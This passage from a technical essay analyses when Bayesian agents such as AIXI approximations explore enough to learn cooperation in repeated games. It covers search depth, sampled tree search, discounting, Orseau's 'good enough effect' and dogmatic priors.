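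The table compares the results for all four games, using the almost consistent horizon. The "gain" is how much more the agent would earn within its search depth if it knew the opponent's rule than if it accepted the opponent's current behavior. The next column multiplies the gain by the prior probability that the agent's mixture assigns to the opponent's sequence of replies up to the first favorable one. That probability is 1/6 for an opponent who requires two moves and 1/12 for one who requires three.

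| Game and depth | Moves required | Cost per move | Gain | Gain × probability | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, 8 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 2.67 | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 1.83 | yes |
| Stag Hunt, 9 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.67 | yes |
| Stag Hunt, 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.33 | no |
| Chicken, 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 1.00 | no |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 8 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.67 | no |
| Stag Hunt, 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | no |
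| Stag Hunt, 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | no |
| Battle of the Sexes, 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | no |

The gain alone does not predict the results. The agent missed a gain of 12 points in Chicken but found one of 10 in the Stag Hunt, where the opponent required one fewer move. Multiplying the gain by the probability ranks all three successes above all six failures. This measure is rough because it leaves out the other branches of the tree, the agent's uncertainty about whether the opponent will continue to cooperate, and the fictitious reward for untested moves. Nine results are also too few to locate the boundary between success and failure exactly, but they follow the same pattern whether or not the required moves are cooperative.

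## How deep the tree must be: a calculation with two possible opponents

Multiplying gain by probability puts the nine results in the right order, but it doesn't give the depth at which exploring becomes worthwhile. We can calculate that depth exactly for a smaller problem, in which the agent knows the rewards and considers only two opponents possible. It faces an n-step tit-for-tat player with probability w, and otherwise a player who always defects. The agent looks m rounds ahead, and it has just defected, so it would have to start a new run of cooperation.

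Both opponents defect until the agent has cooperated n times in a row. Until then the agent learns nothing, and w stays the same. In round n + 1 the tit-for-tat player cooperates and the other one doesn't, which settles the matter. The agent has to choose its own move for that round before it sees the answer, so there are two ways to test the opponent:

- Test A: cooperate n times, and once more in the round in which the answer appears. If the opponent cooperated, keep cooperating (and defect in the last round if that earns more). If it did not, defect from then on.
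- Test B: cooperate n times, then defect in the round in which the answer appears. If the opponent cooperated, rebuild the run with n more cooperative moves and continue as in test A. If it did not, keep defecting.

Other plans can't lower the required depth. A run of fewer than n moves loses points and gives the agent no information, and a run that starts later is the same test with fewer rounds left to benefit from the result.

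### The depth at which exploring pays

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plans earn the following totals over m rounds.

| Plan | Against n-step tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | m | m |
| Test A | 3(m − n) + 1 | m − n − 1 |
| Test B | 3(m − 2n) + 2 | m − n |

Against the tit-for-tat player, test A earns nothing for n rounds, then 3 points per round, and 4 in the last round, when the agent defects. Against the constant defector it earns nothing for n + 1 rounds and 1 point in each of the others. Test A is better than constant defection on average if

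$$w\,[3(m-n)+1]+(1-w)(m-n-1)>m$$

Collecting the terms with w on the left gives

$$w\,(2m-2n+2)>n+1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m>n-1+\frac{n+1}{2w}$$

The formula assumes that m is at least n + 2, so that at least one round remains after the answer. The same steps for test B give m > (5n − 2)/2 + n/(2w), provided that m is at least 2n + 2 and the agent has time to rebuild the run. If there is less time, the agent can take its 4 points in the round of the answer and defect until the end. This is worthwhile only if 3w is greater than n, so with the weights used below, this option matters only for ordinary tit-for-tat.

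For the two-step opponent with w = 1/4 and a depth of 8, test A earns 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 19 points if the opponent is the tit-for-tat player and 5 if it is the constant defector. The average is 19/4 + 15/4 = 8.5 points, half a point more than constant defection. At a depth of 7, the two totals are 16 and 4, which average 7, the same as constant defection, so the agent has no reason to explore. Test B earns 14 or 6 points at depth 8, an average of 8, and does not beat constant defection until depth 9. The smallest useful depth is therefore 8.

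In the Stag Hunt, constant defection earns 2m. Test A earns 4(m − n) against the tit-for-tat player and 2(m − n − 1) against the constant defector, since the agent gains nothing by defecting in the last round. The condition becomes

$$w\,(2m-2n+2)>2(n+1)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m>n-1+\frac{n+1}{w}$$

For test B the condition is m > 3n + 1/2 + n/w. An unanswered cooperative move loses twice as much payoff in the Stag Hunt, so the agent needs about twice as many rounds to recover the loss.

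The next table uses w = 2^−n, so each additional required move halves the opponent's prior weight. It shows the smallest depth at which each test is worth running, and the number of leaves in a full tree of the smaller depth.

| n | w | Prisoner's Dilemma: A / B | Leaves | Stag Hunt: A / B | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 / 2 | 16 | 5 / 6 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 8 / 9 | 65,536 | 14 / 15 | 2.7 × 10^8 |
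| 3 | 1/8 | 19 / 19 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 35 / 34 | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 44 / 42 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 84 / 77 | 2.3 × 10^46 |

With the better test, the agent needs depths of 2, 8, 19 and 42 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 5, 14, 34 and 77 in the Stag Hunt. Test B becomes the better one as w falls, because defecting in the round of the answer saves the agent a point or two if the opponent never responds, and the agent has to rebuild the run only in the unlikely case that the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, test B earns more on average when w is below 1/(3n).

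The 8 in the table is also the depth at which the 2005 agent learned to cooperate with the two-step player, but this is a coincidence. That agent considered a continuous range of possible opponents, many of which might respond to the first cooperative move, and it assigned some probability to cooperation ending after it began. The weight of 1/4 is also an assumption. In the Stag Hunt, the same assumption gives a required depth of 14, while the 2005 agent needed 9.

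### Why the depth grows exponentially

When w is small, the required depth is roughly n/(2w) in the Prisoner's Dilemma and n/w in the Stag Hunt. The exponential growth in the table comes from w, which halves with every step, while the length of the run contributes only the factor n.

If w stays at 1/4, the Prisoner's Dilemma needs depths of 4, 8, 11 and 14 for runs of one to four moves, and 32 for a run of ten. If w is 2^−10, the run of ten needs a depth of 5,145. A prior that falls more slowly gives a depth between these two. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the probability of n − 1 refusals followed by cooperation was 1/(n(n + 1)), and with that value for w, a run of ten needs a depth of 575.

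Poland and Hutter's remark that the agent needs "exponential depth" therefore depends on the prior as much as on search, because it holds if the agent gives exponentially less weight to opponents who require longer runs. Such priors are common in theory, because a prior that favors short descriptions gives less weight to rules with many conditions. But a rule such as "cooperate after ten cooperative moves" still has a short description if ten is replaced by a larger number, so its weight need not halve with each move added to the run.

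The number of leaves grows much faster than the depth. A full tree has 4^m leaves, and in the table m more than doubles with each additional required move, so the number of leaves more than squares. If the depth grows exponentially in n, the number of leaves grows doubly exponentially. With a fixed w, the depth grows only in proportion to n, so the number of leaves grows exponentially.

Even an agent that could search to the end of the game would sometimes be right not to explore. With 100 rounds left in the Prisoner's Dilemma, testing for the three-step player raises the agent's expected total payoff only if w is above about 1.6 per cent. In the Stag Hunt, w must be above about 3.3 per cent. Below these values, the agent loses more on average by testing than it can gain in the remaining rounds.

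### Solving the problem without the tree

The leaf counts measure the work of a method that follows every sequence of moves separately, which the two-opponent problem doesn't require. To choose its next move, the agent needs to know only how many rounds are left, how long its current run of cooperation is, and whether it has identified the opponent.

Only n + 1 values of the run length matter, from 0 to n. For each one, the agent may be undecided about the opponent or certain that it is the tit-for-tat player, which gives 2(n + 1) situations. If the agent is certain that the opponent always defects, the run length no longer matters, so this adds just one more situation, for a total of 2n + 3 for each number of remaining rounds. The agent can compute the value of each situation by dynamic programming, starting from the last round and working backwards using the values it has already found.

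For n = 4 and a depth of 42, the agent has to compute 11 × 42 = 462 values, while the full tree has about 2 × 10^25 leaves. For n = 10 and a depth of 5,145, it has to compute about 118,000 values, which an ordinary computer can calculate in a moment, while the number of leaves in the full tree has 3,098 digits.

The 2005 agent could have used a similar shortcut. Its predictions depend only on the last pair of moves and on eight counts, two for each of the four possible pairs. Branches that agree on these lead to the same predictions, even if the earlier moves came in a different order, so the search could merge them. If the agent already knows the rewards, a search of depth 19 has at most about 2.6 million different combinations at its last level, compared with 2.7 × 10^11 leaves. Poland and Hutter's program passed the whole history down every branch.

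Bayesian planning researchers describe such problems by making the agent's belief part of the state, and call decision problems in this form Bayes-adaptive. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, call the combination of physical state and belief a "hyper-state". In their discrete problems, the belief also reduces to counts of what the agent has observed.

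Hau and Abate add a third component, a small automaton that records the agent's progress through a multi-step task. In the two-opponent problem, the run length records this progress. The 2005 agent's models had no such record. The comparison is limited because Hau and Abate's agent knows from the start which steps its task requires, while an agent facing an unknown opponent has to discover them.

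Larger problems have too many combinations of state and belief to list. Hau and Abate note that an exact solution is often intractable in practice, and they use sampling instead, as most planners of this kind do.

### Sampling the tree

Veness and colleagues published the first practical approximation of AIXI in 2011. They replaced the full search by a method called ρUCT, in which each simulated future has four steps:

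1. Starting from the present, the planner chooses a move for the agent and draws the environment's reply at random, using the mixture's probabilities. It updates the mixture as if the reply had really occurred, then chooses the next move, and continues until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
2. It adds one new point to the tree.
3. From there it plays to the horizon with moves chosen at random. This part of the simulation is called a rollout.
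4. It adds the total reward to the running average at every point it passed.

When time runs out, the agent makes the move with the highest average. In step 1 the planner chooses moves by an upper-confidence rule, which favors moves with a high average but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried:

$$a=\arg\max_a\left[\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}\right]$$

Here V̂(ha) is the average reward after move a at history h. The planner divides it by m(β − α), where m is the number of remaining rounds and β − α is the range of possible rewards. T(h) counts the visits to h, and T(ha) counts how often the planner chose a there. The constant C sets the size of the bonus, and a larger C makes the tree shallower and bushier.

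This rule governs only the agent's moves. The replies are drawn from the mixture, so a series of replies with probability p appears in about a fraction p of the simulations in which the agent makes a given series of moves. In the two-opponent problem, if w is 1/8 and the planner simulates n + 1 cooperative moves 800 times, the opponent responds in about 100 of those simulations.

The time each simulation takes grows only in proportion to its length, but the planner may need many simulations. For n = 3 and w = 1/8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, test A beats constant defection at depth 19 by an average of only a quarter of a point. Each simulation of test A yields either 49 or 15 points, so the sample average varies a lot. Reducing its standard error to half the advantage takes about 8,000 simulations. At depth 38 the advantage is 5 points, and about 90 simulations are enough. A full tree of that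 depth would have more than 10^22 leaves.

These figures assume that the planner already simulates the right plan, which it doesn't do at first. Half of its early moves are defections, so only about one simulation in 16 contains the four cooperative moves that test A requires, and the opponent responds in an eighth of those. About 4 of 500 simulations would therefore include a response.

The random moves in the rollouts also make cooperation look worse. Suppose the agent is certain that it faces the three-step player and cooperates in the first round, giving up 1 point. If all its later moves are random, there is a 1/4 chance that the next two are also cooperative and the opponent cooperates in round 4. That is worth 3 points to the agent, or 0.75 on average. Cooperating first then looks a quarter of a point worse than defecting, even though the agent knows that the opponent will reward it.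 With w = 1/8, it looks about 0.9 points worse.

If C is small, the low early averages lead the planner to defect, and it seldom returns to the cooperative part of the tree. If C is large, the planner keeps trying both moves about equally often, but it spreads its simulations over so many sequences that few simulations continue a run of cooperation. In both cases the low early returns hold down the running average until better ones outweigh them.

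Veness and colleagues show that with a suitable C and enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values of the full tree, but the number of simulations needed can be enormous. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first presented in 2007) gives an example with a chain of D steps. At each step the planner can leave the chain for a guaranteed reward or continue. The reward for leaving is (D − 1)/D at the first step, (D − 2)/D at the second, and so on, while continuing to the end earns 1. The best path looks worse with each step the planner takes along it, much as cooperation looks worse with each cooperative move the opponent doesn't return.

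The upper-confidence rule may then need a number of simulations that grows like a tower of exponentials. Coquelin and Munos attribute this to too little exploration of branches that look bad at first. They also tried a bonus large enough to be safe in every case, but near the root it makes the planner sample all moves almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth.

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) repairs an oversight in the original proofs and extends the result to the rule used in AlphaGo and its successors. For a version of the rule with a larger bonus, the paper's formula gives a worst case of at least 2^1024 simulations at depth 32. The same tree, with two choices per step, has 2^32 leaves, or about 4.3 billion. (The paper prints 2^1024 for depth 25, but the formula gives only 2^16 at that depth.) Upper-confidence search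 often works well in practice, but sampling does not always take less work than enumerating every leaf.

Aslanides ran a milder version of this test. His agent knew its environment exactly, so wrong beliefs could not explain its failures. It could collect 4 points at every step, or go without reward and receive 1,000 points every sixth step. With C = 0.01, the agent kept taking the small reward. With values between 0.05 and 0.5, it found the best policy, and with values of 1 or more, it found the large reward only some of the time. A horizon of six steps was long enough in principle, so the failures came from how the planner distributed its simulations.

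He also found that an agent with a mixture of models needs more simulations than one that knows its environment, because it samples a model as well as a reply, which adds randomness. The number of simulations needed for accurate planning grows exponentially with the horizon, so lengthening the horizon alone helped his agent little.

### Rock-paper-scissors and forced exploration

Veness and colleagues tested their agent in nine environments, including a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. If the opponent has just won a round with rock, it plays rock again. Otherwise it chooses at random. The agent gets 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

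The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, which has a 1/3 chance of happening in each waiting round, and then to play paper and win. On average, the agent waits three rounds for a total of zero points and then wins one round, so it earns 1/4 point per round. An agent that looks only one round ahead has no reason to prefer scissors while it waits, and if it chooses at random it earns 1/10 point per round.

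Veness and colleagues' agent searched four rounds ahead and averaged 0.25, the best possible result. It needed 10,000 rounds of experience and 5,000 simulations per move, and each move's simulations took about 2.5 seconds. A simpler planner, which compared first moves by random rollouts and built no tree, averaged 0.20 with the same number of simulations.

So the agent learned to try to lose a round in order to profit in the next one. But this is much easier than cooperating with the three-step player. While the agent waits for a loss, scissors earns the same on average as any other move, so experimenting doesn't lower its expected reward, and the reward comes one round after the loss.

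The agent also did not have to decide to explore, because during the learning phase it made random moves with a probability that started at 0.999 and was multiplied by 0.99999 each round. After 10,000 rounds that probability was still about 0.90, so the agent gathered nearly all its experience through random play. Veness and colleagues then switched off the random moves and measured the average reward over 5,000 rounds. The score of 0.25 reflects how well the planner used what the agent had learned, but not whether a Bayesian search would have collected that experience by itself.

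They explain that they forced the agent to explore because a horizon long enough for the planner to select every worthwhile experiment required more computing power than they had. They hoped a short search would be enough once the agent knew its environment. They list the need for forced exploration as one of the two main limitations of their approach. The other is the model class, which contains only environments that depend on a limited amount of recent history.

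That class is still much richer than the one Poland and Hutter used. With a long enough memory, it contains three-step tit-for-tat, although the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit needed to describe its structure. Random moves would soon provide enough evidence to overcome a low prior, since three random moves in a row are all cooperative one time in eight.

Another of the nine tests shows more clearly that sampled search can find a sequence of preparatory moves. In "Extended Tiger", the agent sits in front of two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. It can listen only while sitting, and must stand up before opening a door. The tree search averaged 3.97 points per move, while the planner without a tree averaged −0.97. The tree search needed 25,000 simulations per move, and here too the agent had learned the environment partly through random moves.

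### Later Bayes-adaptive planners

Recent planners still build on sampled search, but several of them change the parts that would cause trouble in the cooperation problem. One change concerns the end of the tree. In the standard method for Bayes-adaptive problems, reward beyond the search horizon counts as zero, as Hau and Abate point out. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a neural network to estimate what the agent will earn after the last level. They prove a bound on the error of the planner's estimate:

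$$\bigl|\hat V-V^{*}\bigr|\;\le\;C_0E^{-\gamma_0}+\gamma^{d}\,\varepsilon$$

E is the number of simulations, d is the maximum depth, and ε is the largest error of the network's estimates. C₀ and γ₀ are positive constants, and γ is a discount factor below 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The first term shrinks with more simulations. The second term shrinks with greater depth and with better estimates at the leaves, so good estimates can replace many levels of search.

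In the Prisoner's Dilemma with n = 3 and w = 1/8, a search of depth 8 would be enough if the estimate at the end of the tree correctly added the value of the next eleven rounds. But an agent that has never experienced lasting cooperation cannot learn from its own rewards how much a cooperating opponent is worth, so the estimate would have to come from another source. Chen and colleagues' agent learns from recorded data and from games simulated with its models, so it depends on those models to include the possibility of lasting cooperation.

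Their planner also treats rare replies differently. It adds new replies only gradually, and between additions it returns to the reply it has visited least, so a rare reply, once in the tree, gets a larger share of the visits than its probability. This suits the continuous environments for which Chen and colleagues designed the method, where almost every draw gives a new reply. If the opponent can only cooperate or defect, visiting both replies equally would make cooperation look too likely, unless the planner weighted them by their probabilities.

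*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) divides the simulations into rounds and tries every possible first move once in each round. This is meant to make the comparison between moves less noisy, but it also prevents a few bad early results from cutting off a move at the root. In the cooperation problem, half of all simulations would start with cooperation. Equal visits at the root would not protect the rest of the run, which lies further down the tree.

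Random rollouts remain a weakness. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the standard Bayes-adaptive planner did poorly on a task with a regular structure, at roughly twice the cost of the comparison method D*, and links this result to the rollouts. The planner also learned about each combination of state and action separately, so it could not represent dependencies between combinations. The 2005 agent had a similar drawback because it kept separate counts for each pair of moves.

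Veness and colleagues had already tried replacing the random rollouts with moves predicted from the planner's earlier choices, which clearly improved the agent's results in a small maze. This could backfire against a three-step player. An agent that has mostly defected would also mostly defect in its rollouts, so it would rarely simulate what happens when cooperation continues.

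## Unlimited look-ahead: when a Bayes-optimal agent still stops exploring

Even with an infinitely deep search tree, the agent might never cooperate with the three-step player. Poland and Hutter call infinite depth with discounted losses a "theoretically very appealing" alternative to their own short searches. An agent that searched this way would be Bayes-optimal, meaning no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior and discounting. Whether it ever cooperates depends on how much it cares about distant rounds and what it expects to happen if it tries something new.

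### The self-optimizing theorem

The main favorable result is a theorem in Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, about a Bayesian agent that searches to the end of a game of m rounds. Hutter calls a policy (a complete rule for choosing moves) self-optimizing if, as m grows, its average reward per round approaches the best possible average in every environment of the model class. If such a policy exists, the Bayesian agent's average also approaches the best possible one, whichever environment in the class is the true one.

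The proof is short. Let V*_ν be the highest total reward that any policy can expect in environment ν, and let V^ξ_ν and V^p_ν be the expected totals of the Bayesian agent and of some other policy p. If μ is the true environment, then

$$V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\xi}_{\mu}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_\mu}\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{p}_{\nu}\bigr)$$

Each difference is a shortfall from the best possible result. The Bayesian agent maximizes its weighted average reward over the class, so no policy has a smaller weighted average shortfall. Since no shortfall is negative, the agent's shortfall in μ, multiplied by w_μ, can't exceed its weighted average shortfall.

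We can check this on the two-opponent problem, with a weight of 1/8 on the three-step player. Let p be test A, which cooperates four times and continues only if the opponent has responded. Test A is the best plan against the three-step player and loses 4 points against the constant defector, so its average shortfall is 7/8 × 4 = 3.5 points. The Bayesian agent therefore loses at most 8 × 3.5 = 28 points against the three-step player, however long the game lasts. Constant defection against this player earns 18 of a possible 46 points in 18 rounds, a loss of exactly 28. In a longer game it would lose more than 28, so the agent has to explore. This agrees with the required depth of 19 found earlier.

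Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next observation depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and some policy visits every state repeatedly. A simple policy is good enough for all of these environments. In a game of m rounds, it plays at random for about m^(2/3) rounds, estimates the environment's probabilities from what it observes, and then follows the best plan under those estimates. The random phase takes up about m^(−1/3) of the game, and errors in the estimates reduce the average reward by a similar amount. In a game of a million rounds, both are around 1 per cent, apart from constants that depend on the environment.

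The one-round players of the 2005 experiment are processes of this kind, with some exceptions, such as a player who never cooperates again after defecting once. The uniform prior gives the non-ergodic players a total probability of zero, and Poland and Hutter state that a variant of the theorem therefore covers the ergodic ones. Laplace's rule leads to the same conclusion. However many refusals the agent has seen, its estimate of the chance that the next k attempts will all fail approaches zero as k grows, so another attempt is worth making if enough rounds remain.

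Three-step tit-for-tat is not a one-round player, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. It belongs to the class of players with a three-round memory, and three cooperative moves always get it to cooperate again. Hutter lists higher-order ergodic processes and repeated games among the other cases that admit self-optimizing policies, but he left the proofs for later work. With a suitable class and an ever longer search, the agent should learn to cooperate with this player. If so, the shallow search tree caused the 2005 failure, because the prior would only have delayed the discovery.

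### Discounting in an infinite tree

The theorem assumes an agent whose interest in the future has no fixed limit. Most learning programs instead use geometric discounting, in which a reward k rounds ahead counts γ^k times as much as a reward now, for some γ below 1. This keeps the value of an infinite tree finite, because the weights of all the rounds add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

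The effective horizon is the number of rounds after which only a small share of this total weight remains. If that share is 5 per cent, the effective horizon is 29 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 299 rounds for γ = 0.99. It stays the same throughout the game, so the agent is no more patient in round 10,000 than in round 1.

The next table gives each plan's discounted reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the two-opponent problem, multiplied by 1−γ so that a steady 1 point per round has a value of 1. As before, test B defects in the round when the answer appears and rebuilds the run if the opponent is the tit-for-tat player.

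| Plan | Against n-step tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Test A | 3γ^n | γ^(n+1) |
| Test B | 4γ^n(1−γ) + 3γ^(2n+1) | γ^n |

Weighting the two columns by w and 1−w and comparing the result with 1 gives the prior weight above which each test is worth running:

$$\text{A: }\; w>\frac{1-\gamma^{\,n+1}}{\gamma^{\,n}(3-\gamma)}\qquad\qquad \text{B: }\; w>\frac{1-\gamma^{\,n}}{\gamma^{\,n}\,(3-4\gamma+3\gamma^{\,n+1})}$$

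The table below gives the thresholds for the three-step player. The last column gives the threshold for the better test in the Stag Hunt, derived in the same way.

| γ | Test A | Test B | Stag Hunt, better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0.0030 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 and an infinite tree therefore ignores a three-step player with a weight of 1/8, while an undiscounted agent looking only 19 rounds ahead tests for it. The discounting agent tests for it only if γ is at least about 0.94, where the discount weights of all future rounds add up to about 17. When γ is close to 1, the threshold for test B is roughly n(1−γ)/2, which is the earlier finite-depth rule with 1/(1−γ) in place of the depth. If γ is below about 0.69, even an agent certain that it faces the three-step player prefers to defect, because 3γ³ is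 then less than 1.

Waiting doesn't help an agent below the threshold. Both opponents defect as long as it defects, so neither w nor the agent's effective horizon changes. It makes the same calculation in every round and never explores.

A discount with a growing horizon avoids this. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider the weights 1/(k(k+1)) for round k, under which half of the remaining weight at round t lies in the next t rounds. They compare this to people, who generally become less short-sighted as they get older. With these weights, an agent that gives the three-step player a probability of only 1 per cent starts testing for it at around round 300. With γ = 0.9 or 0.99, it never does. Hutter's theorem for discounted rewards likewise covers ergodic processes only if the effective horizon grows without bound, which it does not do under geometric discounting.

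### A failed try that ends exploration

An agent may also explore at first and then stop. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions and γ = 0.9. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 either pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or never pays. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never paying and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to it starting to pay at step i, so the chance that it pays from the start (i = 0) is 1/4.

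If the agent always takes action 0, its future value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of earning 1 forever. Otherwise, it earns nothing for one step and 0.5 afterwards, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying action 1 is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, above the 0.5 from always taking action 0, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on.

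Suppose instead that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The starting steps that remain had a combined prior weight of 1/204, so "never" now has a weight of 102/103. Even if we assume that another try would bring a reward of 1 forever in all the other cases, it is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes action 0 from then on. If action 1 begins to pay at step 101, the agent forever earns half of what it could have earned.

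By the same arithmetic, after a failed try at step s, the remaining starting steps have a total weight of 1/(s+3), and no further try can be worthwhile once s is at least (2γ−1)/(1−γ). This threshold is step 8 for γ = 0.9 and step 98 for γ = 0.99, so a more patient agent explores for longer but still stops.

This agent stops exploring because, given its evidence, it expects another try to lower its total reward. This happens even though it reasons correctly and its model class contains the true environment.

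### Orseau's result

In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that this problem affects AIXI itself, and extended the proof to agents with an infinite horizon and to any prior fixed in advance. The proof concerns asymptotic optimality, which an agent achieves if, in every environment of the class, the value of its future behavior approaches the value of the best possible behavior from the same point on. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI achieves a weaker version, in which the agent only has to be optimal on average over time.

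*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof that needs only a few steps:

1. In one environment, a safe action always pays 1/2. Another action leads into a stretch without reward, which is long enough to use up nearly all of the agent's discounted future. If the agent enters it at step t, what remains is worth at most 1/t.
2. Suppose that the agent kept entering this stretch forever. It learns to predict the results of its own behavior correctly, so its expected reward on entering would shrink towards zero.
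3. The environment is deterministic, and the agent has seen nothing that contradicts it, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w. The agent can therefore always expect at least w/2 from playing safe. At some point this is more than it expects from exploring, and from then on it plays safe.
4. A second environment is identical up to that point, and afterwards pays 1 for the action the agent no longer takes. The agent earns 1/2 per step where it could earn 1.

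Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It doesn't contradict the self-optimizing theorem, whose condition fails here. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that no policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments. The theorem also requires the comparison policies to do well starting from the history that the Bayesian agent itself produces, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes as a source of great confusion. A Bayesian agent that takes over from a policy that has explored thoroughly will know enough to act well, but it might not have explored as thoroughly on its own.

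Lattimore and Hutter show that non-Bayesian agents share part of the problem. They consider an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. An agent whose behavior becomes optimal there must eventually stop making long runs of "down" moves. In a second environment, such a run unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down" move, but only after the agent has stopped making these runs, so it never finds out. The run has to cover a quarter of the agent's discounted future, which takes three moves in a row for γ = 0.9. Apart from the delay in its availability, the hidden reward then closely resembles the cooperation of three-step tit-for-tat. A deterministic agent can be asymptotically optimal in both environments only if the definition of optimality allows occasional lapses.

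### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter found that a prior can prevent exploration from the start. Take any computable policy π as the agent's habit, and let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, with rewards between 0 and 1. They construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, it gets a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

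$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights add up to less than 1, which their definition of a mixture allows.) After normalization, ν has a weight of 1/(1+ε) and ξ has a weight of ε/(1+ε). As long as the agent keeps to its habit, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can change these weights.

Departing from the habit earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The habit is therefore the only optimal choice whenever the agent expects it to earn more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that departing will earn it nothing, and it abandons the habit only if it expects to earn at most 0.01 by continuing. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. In one of their examples, an agent predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which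 is worse than random guessing, but never tries anything else.

Leike and Hutter say that we should consider this prior unnatural, but it is hard to exclude by a simple rule. They measure how far a prior departs from an ordinary one by the number of extra bits that one universal computer needs to imitate another. The dogmatic computer needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01.

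In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can express the same belief with two opponents. Suppose that both players have cooperated so far. The agent gives weight q to an unforgiving opponent, who defects forever after a single defection by the agent, and weight 1−q to an opponent who always cooperates. Continued cooperation earns 3 points per round against either. Defecting once earns 4 points and reveals the opponent's type. After that, the agent earns 1 point per round from the unforgiving opponent or 4 from the other. Testing is worthwhile if

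$$q\,(4-3\gamma)+4(1-q)>3\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q<\frac{1}{3\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.9, an agent that gives the unforgiving opponent a weight above 0.37 never defects. Since both opponents behave identically while it cooperates, it never learns which one it faces. If the opponent is the one that always cooperates, the agent gives up 1 point per round indefinitely.

Greater patience makes this agent more cautious. The threshold falls to 0.34 for γ = 0.99 and approaches 1/3 as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent has more to lose from permanent punishment. Patience had the opposite effect with the three-step player, where a longer horizon reduced the weight required for exploration almost to zero. Leike and Hutter make the related observation that an agent with a one-step horizon is too short-sighted for any threat to deter it.

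However, the threat of punishment can't by itself keep an agent in mutual defection. An agent that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma always gets at least 1 point, so an opponent who already defects every time can't punish it any further.

### Defect or correct decision

Leike and Hutter regard the lack of exploration as a defect. A discounting agent has to start exploiting what it knows early, while it still relies heavily on its prior, and it may never collect the evidence that would correct that prior. A program that only predicts doesn't have this problem because it receives the same data whatever it predicts, whereas an agent's choices determine which data it gets. Researchers have therefore added separate exploration rules to Bayesian agents.

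Any added exploration would, however, lower the agent's expected reward under its own beliefs. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a set of levers in which the first pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the first lever pays 0.95, any of ten others could be the winner, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Trying one of the ten and returning to the first lever if it fails is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.87. This is less than the 0.95 from staying with the first lever, so the agent should not search, even though it knows a better lever exists. With γ = 0.99, trying the levers one after another is worth about 0.956, so the agent should search.

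The case for caution is stronger when a mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that tries everything is in danger of destroying itself, so they consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

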